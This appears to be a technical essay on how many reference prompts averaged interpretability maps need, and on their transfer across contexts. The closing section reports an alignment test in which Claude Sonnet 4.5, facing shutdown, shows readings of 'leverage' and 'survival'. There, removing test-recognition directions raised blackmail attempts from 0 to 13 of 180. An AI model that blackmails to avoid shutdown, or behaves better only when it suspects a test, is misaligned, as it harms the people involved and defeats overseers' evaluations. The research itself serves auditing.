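Suppose a researcher draws n prompts independently from the reference distribution and computes a map mᵢ for each. Let M be the average map over the whole distribution, and let dᵢ = mᵢ − M. The error of the sample average is then (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n.

Squaring the length of this error gives n terms of the form ‖dᵢ‖² and many cross terms of the form dᵢ·dⱼ. The cross terms have an expected value of zero, because the prompts are independent and each dᵢ averages to zero. If V is the expected value of ‖dᵢ‖², the expected squared error is nV/n², or V/n. Taking the square root and dividing by the length of M gives

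relative error = c/√n, where c = √V/‖M‖.

For a matrix, the length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The constant c is the typical relative error of a map from a single prompt. It depends on the model, the layer, the method and the reference distribution, but not on the number of prompts. If the error is 4% at 100 prompts, then c = 0.04 × √100 = 0.4, and an error of 1% needs (0.4/0.01)² = 1,600 prompts. If c is four times as large in another layer, the error there is 16% at 100 prompts. That layer needs sixteen times as many prompts to reach the same error, so 1,600 for 4% and 25,600 for 1%.

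A large c can mean that the per-prompt maps differ greatly in size, or that they mostly cancel and leave a short average. Context coherence, which measures how consistent a direction's effect is across contexts, captures the cancellation. If a direction's effect has the same size in every context and its coherence is ρ, then c = √(1/ρ² − 1). Lower coherence gives a larger c, so the directions that the average suppresses are also the hardest to estimate. The direction from the last section that reverses in 5% of contexts has a coherence of 0.9, so c is 0.48 and 24 independent contexts bring the error down to 10%. A direction with a coherence of 0.1 has a c of about 10 and needs 9,900 contexts for the same error.

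A single error figure for a whole matrix can hide a large relative error in a small entry. If a matrix has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an error of 0.1 in the smaller diagonal entry is 1% of the matrix's norm but 100% of that entry.

### A few extreme prompts

The law describes an average over many possible reference sets, so a single set can mislead if a few of its prompts have very large maps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobians of single positions and prompts sometimes have such heavy tails that it matters whether one takes their mean or their median.

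Suppose an entry of the map is 1 on 99% of prompts and 101 on the other 1%. Its average is 2 and c is about 5, so the typical error at 100 prompts is 50%. A set of 100 prompts also has a 37% chance of containing none of the extreme ones. In that case the entry is 1 on every prompt in the set, so the set's average is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero.

The median of this entry is 1 at almost any sample size. It looks much more stable than the mean, but it estimates the typical value instead of the average, so adding prompts will not move it to the average of 2. Excluding outliers has the same effect. Either choice may be sensible, but it changes what the researcher is estimating as well as how precise the estimate is.

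A simple check is to remove the prompt with the largest map and average again. If removing one prompt in a hundred noticeably changes the result, the set is too small for a reliable mean. Another check is to plot the error against the number of prompts, since the error should halve each time the number quadruples. If it falls more slowly, or in jumps, a few prompts are probably dominating the average, and the c estimated from a small pilot will be unreliable.

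### Why to count prompts instead of tokens

A sequence of 128 tokens gives the Jacobian lens up to 128 source positions, so 100 sequences give 12,800. These positions aren't independent, because positions in the same sequence share a topic, a style and much of their earlier text. If each position has variance σ² and any two positions in the same prompt have a correlation of r, the average over n prompts of T positions has a variance of

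σ²/(nT) × [1 + (T − 1)r].

With a correlation of only 0.1, the factor in brackets is 13.7. The 12,800 positions then provide as much information as about 930 independent ones, and a researcher who treated them all as independent would understate the error by a factor of 3.7. Doubling the length of every prompt and doubling the number of prompts each roughly double the computation, but the first raises the effective number of positions only to about 970, while the second raises it to about 1,870.

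The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration. The effective number could be even lower, because Yan and colleagues found that some positions influence the average much more than others.

Averaging over positions within each prompt first, then measuring the spread among the n prompt averages, accounts for any correlation between positions without having to estimate it. The same reasoning applies to excerpts from one document or questions written from one template, since ten prompts that are near copies count as little more than one.

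Prompt length also changes which effects enter the average. In a longer prompt, a hidden state can influence more distant tokens, so changing the length changes the reference distribution too.

### The split-half test

The most direct way to measure sampling error is to fit the map twice on different prompts:

1. Shuffle the prompts and divide them into two halves, A and B. Keep excerpts from the same document, or questions from the same template, in the same half.
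2. Fit a map on each half with identical settings.
3. Subtract one map from the other, and divide the length of the difference by the length of the average of the two maps.
4. Halve the result. This estimates the relative error of the map fitted on all the prompts.
5. Apply both maps to the same new prompts and compare what the maps are for, such as the top words of a lens or the change in behaviour from a steering vector.
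6. Repeat with several random splits to see how much the results vary.

Step 4 works because the two maps can be written as M + E_A and M + E_B, where M is the true average and E_A and E_B are the maps' errors. Subtracting one map from the other leaves E_A − E_B, so the test doesn't require knowing M. Averaging the two maps gives an error of (E_A + E_B)/2. Because the errors are independent, their sum and difference have the same expected squared length, so the error of the combined map is about half the difference between the two maps. If two halves of a 100-prompt set differ by 8%, the full set has an error of about 4%, as in the example above.

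For steering vectors, the cosine similarity between the halves is often easier to interpret. If the halves have similarity r, two vectors that each use the full number of prompts have an expected similarity of 2r/(1 + r), so 0.90 becomes 0.95. This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies it to repeated measurements of how irrelevant text affects a model's answers to each question. On one benchmark, the lowest correlation between halves was 0.60, which the formula raises to 0.75.

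For a Jacobian lens, the researcher should subtract the identity matrix's contribution before comparing, because it makes any two lenses look more alike.

The halves also need to be disjoint. Researchers often compare a map from n prompts with one from a larger set of N that contains them. The expected squared difference is then V(1/n − 1/N) instead of V/n. The difference is zero at n = N, however inaccurate the maps are, so a curve that flattens near the full set doesn't show that the full set is large enough.

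Even maps from disjoint halves can agree by accident. In the example with extreme prompts, there is a 37% chance that a 100-prompt set contains none of them, in which case the maps from its two halves agree exactly and both are wrong by half.

Step 5 matters because a large matrix error can be harmless. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 entries and the true lens matrix only rotates them, so that a word whose direction lines up exactly with the state scores 1. If a 40% matrix error is spread evenly over all the entries, it changes a typical score by 0.4/√4,096, or about 0.006. A concept that scores 0.1 remains visible, but two words whose scores differ by 0.005 could easily swap ranks. Real sampling error is unlikely to be this evenly spread, but the example suggests why identifying strong concepts can take far fewer prompts than getting a stable ranking of all words.

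### Jacobian lenses

Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on between 1 and 1,000 sequences and repeated their recovery and removal tests with each lens. The Jacobian lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10 sequences, and more sequences brought only modest improvements.

Under the square-root law, going from 10 to 1,000 sequences reduces the matrix error by a factor of ten, so most of that reduction made little difference to these scores. Many changes in rank don't affect the result of the recovery test. Ten prompts may therefore be enough to tell whether the model represents "Mars", but the experiment doesn't show that ten are enough to compare the scores of two similar words.

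Researchers have used small sets of reference prompts. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* mainly uses 25 sequences of 128 tokens for a model with 27 billion parameters. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) fitted a lens on 100 Wikipedia passages to look for signs of uncertainty in a reasoning model. They note that the reference code suggests roughly that number.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* built its lens from only 24 texts, cut to 128 tokens each, but averaged its count of words such as "false" over whole responses and many facts. Averaging reduces the noise from individual hidden states. It may not remove error in the lens itself, because every reading uses the same matrix. If the 24 texts happened to bias the lens towards "wrong", the count would be too high on every response. Comparing two versions of a model through the same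 lens is safer, since much of a constant bias cancels.

In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the measured error of lenses fitted on 128-token Wikipedia passages fell in proportion to 1/√n, as the square-root law predicts, with a different constant for each layer. The error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, probably because more of the network lies between an early layer and the output, so the prompt has more opportunity to change the effect of a hidden state.

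Each prompt also takes longer for early layers, because the backward passes have to travel further. On one L4 GPU, a pass took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 for every layer it crossed, and each prompt needed 128 batched passes, so a prompt took about 5 seconds for layer 20 and 24 seconds for layer 4. If 100 prompts are enough for layer 20, they take about 9 minutes. Reaching the same relative error at layer 4 takes 1,600 prompts and over 10 hours. The passes that reach layer 4 also produce the Jacobians for every later layer, so the earliest layer a researcher needs determines how long the whole fit takes. Skipping the first third of the network, where readouts are mostly noise, therefore saves a lot of time.

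More prompts can't correct the error from replacing a curved function with a linear map. The lens on GPT-2 medium predicted the next token worse than the logit lens. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives more weight to what the residual stream passes straight through, raised the lens's score at layer 12 to 0.294, above the logit lens's 0.275. This suggests that the lens gave some directions too much weight, which a larger corpus might not have fixed. These measurements come from one small model, and some use only 32 test examples, so the factor of four between layers may not hold for larger models.

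The same-language lenses that He and colleagues fitted on Ministral come closest to a full split-half test. Their top words rarely differed at the later layers, so 100 texts seem nearly enough for finding the top word there.

### A lens for images

*JLD*, a measure of how different two images look, also uses an averaged Jacobian, and its lens stabilizes after relatively few images. The lens keeps 64 of the 384 directions in an image model's early features, so two random lenses would have a subspace overlap of about 0.17. Lenses fitted on 10, 25 and 50 images overlapped the final 100-image lens by 0.877, 0.916 and 0.963, respectively. Even lenses fitted on a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with the final lens.

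Changing the images affected the lens little more than the other randomness in the fit did. The method crops the images at random and estimates the Jacobians with random probes. Repeating the fit with fresh crops and probes gave an overlap of 0.962, and lenses fitted to separate halves of the images overlapped the full lens almost as closely. The lens is used to measure distances that match human judgements, and this match changed even less. With 10 images, the correlation between the measured distances and human judgements was within 0.002 of its value with 100.

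These numbers probably don't apply to language models, because *JLD* averages the squared Jacobian JᵀJ instead of J. Suppose a slope is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Its average is 0, which takes many samples to estimate accurately, but its square is 1 on every input, so one sample gives the exact average of the square. Squaring removes the cancellation that makes c large, but it also discards the sign, which a lens needs to show whether a hidden state makes a word more or less likely.

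### Steering vectors

A steering vector averaged from few prompt pairs is longer as well as noisier. The expected squared length of an average over n differences is ‖M‖²(1 + c²/n), where M is the true mean. With c = 3, a vector from one pair is about 3.2 times as long as the true mean, one from nine pairs 1.4 times, and one from a hundred pairs 1.04 times. The extra length comes from the peculiarities of those pairs, so at a fixed steering strength the small-sample vector pushes the model much harder in irrelevant directions.

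Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested how the number of samples used to build a steering vector affects two Llama 3 models. They built vectors for traits such as honesty and power-seeking from multiple-choice questions, then tested the steered models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, at a steering strength of +2. The table shows the average change in exam score, in percent, for each number of samples.

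| Samples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 13 | +3.6 | −9.3 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

Most of the damage disappeared by the fifth sample. Hao and colleagues report that the 8B model did best with 89 samples and the 70B model with 55, but the differences beyond five samples are small and irregular, so this ordering could be due to chance.

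The effect on the trained behaviours took longer to settle, at around 100 samples. Vectors from 160 samples performed almost identically to vectors from five times as many. However, these curves average over all the traits, so they could hide a trait that needed many more samples. The best achievable effect varied between traits with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied both the number of examples and the steering strength. For a vegan persona, vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose and ruined the text only at higher strengths. Steering improved as the sets grew, even though the difference between the positive and negative activations shrank. The length formula predicts this, because the lost length is mostly noise. Since vector length varies with set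 size, an experiment on sample size should either rescale all vectors to the same length or tune the strength for each one; otherwise it partly measures the effect of stronger steering.

The number of pairs needed for a stable direction depends on the behaviour. The expected cosine between an average over n pairs and the true mean is about 1/√(1 + c²/n), where c is the spread of the individual differences around their mean, divided by the length of that mean. Braun measured the ratio of difference length to vector length. If all the differences for a behaviour are equally long, those ratios give c = 1.7 for the easiest behaviours and at least 3.9 for the hardest. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 would then take about 28 pairs for the easiest behaviours and at least 139 for the hardest.

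Braun also measured this convergence by comparing vectors from random subsets with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, which is close to the calculated figure for the hard behaviours. But the subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the cosines. For a dataset that just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs, correcting for the overlap would give a cosine of about 0.93 with the true mean, and only about 0.86 between two vectors from separate sets of 150.

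Whether a similarity of 0.86 is enough depends on the use. Vectors with much lower similarity can change the same answers equally well, so someone who only wants to steer can test the effect and stop adding prompts when it levels off. Someone who wants to interpret the direction, or subtract it from another one, needs the vector itself to be stable.

### Baselines and replacement values

Expected gradients involves two sample sizes, the number of baselines drawn from the reference set and the size of the set itself, which is a sample from a larger population. Drawing more baselines makes the average over the set more precise, but it doesn't make the set more representative of that population.

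In the product example f = x₁x₂, the population of baselines was 90% (2, 0) and 10% (0, 3), which gives attributions of 0.6 and 5.4. If the researcher collects only ten baselines, there is a 35% chance that all of them are (2, 0). The first feature's attribution is then 0, however many draws the algorithm makes from this set.

Features with small average attributions need the most baselines. In the example, both attributions have a standard deviation of 1.8 across baselines, so c is 3 for the first feature and 1/3 for the second. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 900 baselines for the first feature and 12 for the second. Checking completeness can't show whether there are enough baselines, because the attributions add up to 6 even with a single baseline.

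Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their maps of small images, but only one per example when they trained a network to have smoother attributions. A single sample gives a very noisy map, but it is enough for training because the errors average out over many examples and steps. An explanation of one prediction can only average out errors over its own samples. In Random Baseline Shapley, each additional baseline takes more computation, because the algorithm runs the model on every combination of features it tests with every baseline. Testing 1,000 combinations against 100 baselines takes 100,000 runs.

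Mean ablation needs fewer reference prompts, because in the linear calculation, estimating the mean from twenty prompts adds only 5% to the squared error. If each token position has its own mean, only prompts long enough to reach that position count towards the twenty. Testing a circuit replaces many activations at once, and later layers can combine the errors in those replacements in ways the linear calculation doesn't cover. The circuit's score should therefore be computed twice, with means from separate halves of the reference set.

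### When more prompts stop helping

All of these tests measure how well the sample represents the distribution it was drawn from. If the map for the prompts of interest differs from M by a relative amount b, the expected squared error for those prompts is b² + c²/n. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the root-mean-square error is 50.2% at 100 prompts and 50.0% at 1,600. Over the same range, a split-half test would show a fourfold improvement, from 4% to 1%.

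Comparing two reference distributions at two sample sizes separates sampling error from the lasting difference between them. Suppose a lens fitted on web text and one fitted on chat transcripts differ by 30% when each uses 100 prompts, and by 27% when each uses 400. Sampling error contributes to the squared difference in proportion to 1/n, so removing that contribution leaves a lasting difference of about 26%. He et al. found a similar plateau on Qwen, where English and Chinese lenses disagreed about as often with 300 texts each as with 100, although tripling the texts should have reduced the sampling error by 42%. Each lens can therefore be a stable estimate for its own language without estimating the right average for the other.

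## Testing a map on prompts unlike its reference set

Testing whether an averaged map holds for prompts from a different source requires prompts from that source, a control for sampling error, and an experiment on the model.

### A test in five steps

1. Name the shift, meaning the way the new prompts differ from the reference set. It could be their language, topic, format, system prompt or conversation length.
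2. Hold out some of the new prompts for testing.
3. Compute the same quantity on the held-out prompts and compare it with the averaged map.
4. Refit the map on a rival reference set from the new distribution. As a control, also refit it on a fresh sample from the original distribution.
5. Use the map to predict how an intervention will change the model's output on the held-out prompts, then carry out the intervention.

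It's best to test one shift at a time. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, translates English questions into Chinese while keeping their meaning, structure and target behaviour, so any loss of steering is probably due to the change of language. The benchmark also counts building a vector from fewer examples as a distribution shift, but this tests sampling error, and a vector can fail it even when its reference prompts match the test prompts.

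The held-out prompts shouldn't overlap with the alternative reference set or be used to choose the layer and steering strength. Tuning on them would adapt the method to the new distribution and make the original map look better than it is.

Step 3 can follow Ostrow and colleagues, who compared the singular values of individual Jacobians with those of their mean. But singular values only describe how much a matrix stretches its input, so two matrices can have the same singular values and still send every vector in opposite directions, as a quarter turn left and a quarter turn right do. A more direct test for a lens is to pick a few words of interest, compute the slope of each word's score on each held-out prompt, and take the cosine between that slope and the word's lens vector.

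Step 4 works best with two fits from each source. Let S_A and S_B be the differences between the two fits within each source, and let D be the difference between fits from different sources. If all fits use the same number of prompts, then

lasting difference ≈ √(D² − (S_A² + S_B²)/2).

If the fits differ by 8% within the original source, 12% within the rival source and 30% between the two, the lasting difference is about 28%. If the difference between sources were 11% instead, the lasting difference would be 4%. He et al. used this design for their English and Chinese lenses on Ministral.

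The intervention in step 5 should start small. For f(h) = h² at h = −2, the local slope is −4, so adding 0.1 to h should lower the output by about 0.4, and it lowers it by 0.39. Adding 5 should lower the output by 20, but it raises it by 5. A map is wrong for a prompt if it fails even for small changes, but failure only for large changes is due to the model's curvature.

The intervention also needs a control vector of the same length. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made one by randomly dividing the training examples into two groups and subtracting one group's mean from the other's. This is the usual way to make a steering vector, except that the random split removes the link to the concept.

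Measuring the separation between positive and negative activations is a check that takes less compute and can be run before any intervention. Braun linked this separation to reliable steering in one model, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link across several model families. Separation measured only on the training prompts can't reveal a shift, so it should also be measured on the held-out prompts.

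### Reading the results

| Refits | Intervention on held-out prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rival refits differ no more than same-source refits | The map works | No mismatch of practical size for this shift |
| Rival refits differ more | Only the rival map works | Reference mismatch |
| Rival refits differ more | Both maps work equally well | The difference doesn't matter for this behaviour |
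| Either result | Both maps read the concept well, but neither changes the behaviour | Correlation without control |
| Same-source refits already differ a lot | Results vary from refit to refit | Too few prompts to tell |

The first result applies only to the shift tested. A lens that survives a change from English to German may still fail on Chinese.

A large difference between refits is a reason to run the intervention, but it doesn't show that the refits will change the model's outputs differently. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added a perpendicular vector to a steering vector and compared the model's outputs under the original vector and the sum. The outputs differed little in most conditions, including after a change of topic or genre. The largest differences, about 0.7 standard deviations, were for truthfulness and agreeableness on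 ordinary prompts. The paper attributes these differences to noisy classifiers.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that being able to predict a behaviour from a model's activations didn't guarantee being able to change it by steering. They added misleading cues to exam questions, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong answer, and tried to steer models into mentioning the cue in their reasoning. On MMLU, linear classifiers could tell from the activations whether the model would mention the cue. Their AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged over four cues, was 0.84 for Gemma-3 4B and 0.89 for Qwen-3.5 9B. Steering had almost no effect on either model on MMLU, though it was tested only with the professor cue. The classifiers and the steering vectors used different directions, so another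 direction might still control the behaviour.

### Steering vectors under changed instructions

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) carried out an early and thorough test of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, building the vectors with Panickssery and colleagues' procedure. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and at each one measured the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these differences against steering strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

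Even without a shift, steerability varied widely between inputs. For several datasets, the slope was negative on almost half the inputs. Some of this variation came from the answer labels. In one dataset, the vector worked better when the matching answer was B, and in another when it was A. In many datasets, it was also easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No".

Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, so this differs from the confounds described earlier. Balancing keeps the label out of the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector under both labels. If the slope is +3 when the matching answer is A and −1 when it is B, the average is +1, but steering still has the opposite of the intended effect on half of the inputs. Labels explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

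For the shift, Tan and colleagues inserted an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They put it either in the system prompt or before the user's question. Some vectors came from prompts without the instruction. Others came from prompts whose system message encouraged the behaviour, and were tested on prompts where the user discouraged it, or the reverse. They measured transfer from setting A to setting B as

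relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B),

where s(v_A, B) is the steerability in setting B of a vector built in setting A. The denominator comes from a rival refit, so a value of 1 means that the original vector does as well as one built for the new setting. They rescaled the vectors to the same length before comparing them.

The steering vectors often transferred to the new prompts. Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting tended to remain so after the shift, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, the vectors worked less well, especially in Qwen, and for several behaviours a reasonable change of prompt made them fail. Most vectors came from about 400 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason.

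Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, but the relationship was weak. The difference in behaviour had a correlation with relative steerability of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. It correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity between the two settings' vectors, at −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. Even a weak relationship with steerability is a problem in practice, because people usually steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

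These chat models were small by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice answers and one-sentence instructions. A long conversation or a change of task could be a much larger shift from the reference prompts.

### The same recipe in different models

A reference set that works for one model may not work for another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task into a vector that should let the model do the task without seeing any examples. The function vectors were built from prompts with ten examples, and the task vectors used the hidden state from a prompt with five. The test prompts contained no examples, so their format also differed from that of the reference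 prompts.

The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the model gets with five examples in its prompt. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capitals and translation.

| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
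| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination, and the tuned function vectors also use the best strength and number of heads. The best settings differed greatly between models. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions with function vectors and worse with task vectors.

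The third method, DoLa, compares the final layer's token probabilities with those of an earlier layer to favour factual answers, and doesn't average over prompts. Its effect also varied between models, raising one truthfulness score from 0.41 to 0.52 on Llama 1 7B but lowering it from 0.63 to 0.46 on Qwen 2 72B. Reference prompts therefore can't explain all of the variation between models. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training stages but found no clear pattern.

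Tan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because the ranking of datasets was similar in their two models (a correlation of 0.77 without a shift and 0.59 with one). The two findings are compatible, because the same behaviours can be easiest to steer in both models even if one model responds much less to every vector. A researcher who changes models should therefore repeat the intervention test, even with the same prompts.

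### When the choice of reference set hardly matters

Nguyen and colleagues built a steering vector for each of several settings and tested it in all the others. They varied the cue on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, then varied the dataset while keeping the professor cue fixed. Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, where it raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA.

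Vectors from other settings did about as well as vectors from the setting under test. Across the three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but only at 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on the dataset it came from. For cues, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The higher figures are inflated because both measurements used the same test questions. With separate halves of the questions, the 0.97 fell to 0.75 and the 0.87 to 0.41, though much of that drop comes from the smaller samples.

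A new reference set wouldn't have helped much here, because the effect depended mainly on the prompts being steered. However, Nguyen and colleagues used the test data to choose a different layer for each setting, so their results don't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the layer.

Other traits transfer less well. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied vectors for writing traits to summaries and emails. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models tested, while a tweet-like style became stronger. Headers may transfer less well than cue mentions because a header serves different purposes in an essay and an email, whereas mentioning a cue is much the same act in any exam.

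### Does adapting to the input help?

Some newer methods adapt the intervention to the prompt. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the positive and negative activations into clusters, pairs the clusters, and stores one direction per pair. For each new input, it uses either the nearest cluster's direction or the direction most closely aligned with the current activation. The method needs no training, but a prompt far from every cluster still gets one of the stored directions.

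*Learning to Steer* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, uses two contrasting prompts for each input and takes the difference between their hidden states as the steering vector. Nobody can write such prompts for every request a deployed model receives, so the method learns to predict the vector from the input. The predictor then has its own reference set and may fail on inputs unlike those in that set. *Where to Steer* (2026) instead predicts the best layer to steer for each input.

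Yang and colleagues built interventions for 50 concepts from English examples, then tested them on instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Their overall score, from 0 to 2, combines how clearly the reply expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The table shows the gain over the unsteered model for two sizes of Gemma 2.

| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
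|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| S-PSR | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Written instruction | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

The difference in means is an ordinary steering vector. The next four methods adapt to the model's activations. S-PSR learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token at one layer, and A-PSR does the same at all layers. HyperSteer and FLAS use a separate network to compute the intervention from the activations and a description of the concept.

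All four adaptive methods had larger gains than the plain vector in every column, but they didn't consistently narrow the gap between languages. On the 9B model, the plain vector kept 88% of its English gain, compared with 96% for A-PSR, 93% for S-PSR, 76% for HyperSteer and 70% for FLAS. The two PSR methods learn from the same instructions that the last row adds to the prompt. Those instructions transferred well by themselves, so PSR's robustness may not come from its ability to adapt.

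The plain vector failed on two parts of the score, relevance and fluency. On the 2B model, its effect on the concept was almost the same in English (0.314) and the other languages (0.309), so measuring only the concept would have suggested almost perfect transfer. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

### Choosing a remedy

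If the test does reveal a mismatch, there are three main ways to reduce it.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| One map from a mixed reference set | Prompts from each context | The map is a compromise between contexts |
| A separate map for each context | A full reference set and fit per context, plus a rule for choosing the map | Differences within each context, and wrong choices of map |
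| A gradient on each prompt | At least one backward pass per prompt and output of interest | Curvature, when the intervention is large |

A mixed set takes the least work to use, and it can work well when the contexts need similar maps. Nguyen and colleagues built one vector from all three datasets for Gemma-3 12B. It raised mentions of the cue by 15 percentage points across the combined test questions, compared with about 14 for the three separate vectors. But when two contexts have opposite effects, the effects cancel in an even mixture, and the resulting map is useless in both.

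The choice between mixed and separate maps also depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a researcher has N prompts, half from each of two contexts whose true maps differ by Δ, and the maps from single prompts have variance V within each context. The mixed map has an expected squared error of Δ²/4 + V/N in either context. A separate map has only half the prompts, so its error is 2V/N. Separate maps are therefore better when

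N > 4V/Δ².

This takes only 10 prompts with the lens figures used earlier (a single-prompt error of 40% and a lasting difference of 26%). It would take more than 530 for a steering vector with a single-prompt error of 300% and the same lasting difference, so with fewer prompts than that, the mixed set is better even though the contexts differ.

Separate maps can also help in practice. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) built a vector for each of 12 languages and tested them on maths problems. Average accuracy was 65.9% with a language's own vector, 63.6% with the nearest language's vector and 62.4% with a random vector of the same length. The nearest language's vector kept only about a third of the gain over a random one. Fitting a Jacobian lens on a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 11 GPU-hours per 100 prompts, so fitting twelve lenses on 100 prompts each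 would take about 132 GPU-hours. *JLD* advises keeping the fitting images separate from the test data, and storing each fitted lens with a list of its images and the random seed so that others can compare independent fits.

A gradient computed on the prompt itself uses no reference distribution, so it has no sampling error or reference mismatch. It is the best choice for predicting the effect of a small change on that prompt. Computing the gradient of one word's score takes little compute, but a full local Jacobian can take thousands of backward passes. Steering a 500-token reply this way could require a new gradient for every token, because each new token changes the context. The gradient also can't isolate the general disposition that the Jacobian lens is meant to measure.

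A written instruction may work better than any of these remedies for someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, no activation-based method expressed the concept more strongly than the written instruction without also causing more side effects overall.

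## Using averaged maps on deception, jailbreak and evaluation prompts

Safety auditors want to read a model's hidden states when it lies, when someone tries to bypass its safeguards, or when it suspects it is being tested. Ordinary text contains few such contexts, so they barely affect a map averaged over it. Suppose they make up a share ε of the contexts used to fit the map, and their average map differs from the average over the rest by Δ. The fitted map then differs from their average by (1 − ε)Δ. If they are one context in a thousand, including them reduces this error by only 0.1%. At that rate, a corpus of 100 independent passages has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

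The mismatch may go beyond topic. The default corpus for a Jacobian lens consists of 128-token passages that resemble pretraining data. Some of these passages may be stories about liars, but in an audit the model itself tells the lie, often in a long transcript full of emails and tool calls.

### Why generic text may still be the right reference

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* counters that averaging is meant to discard how a particular prompt uses a concept and keep the model's general disposition to voice it. An auditor may want this disposition because a lying model avoids saying some of what it represents.

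Suppose that on ordinary text, one unit of some direction raises the score of the word "fake" by 1, but when the model lies, later layers suppress the word and the direction has no effect on its score. A hidden state with 3 units of the direction then gets a score of 3 from a generic lens and 0 from a lens fitted only on lies. The lens fitted on lies correctly predicts that the model won't say "fake", but the generic lens is the better lie detector because it keeps the signal the auditor is looking for.

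This defence of the generic lens assumes that the model represents "fake" along the same direction when it lies as it does in ordinary text. If the model uses a different direction when it lies, and that direction has no average effect on "fake" in ordinary text, the generic lens gives 0, while a lens fitted on lies might find the concept. High context coherence on ordinary text can't rule this out, so a generic lens has to be tested on rare prompts to find out whether it works on them.

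### Audits of Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues applied lenses fitted on 1,000 pretraining-like prompts to transcripts from alignment tests. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" on the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" on the shutdown announcement. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

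To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", from the residual stream. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

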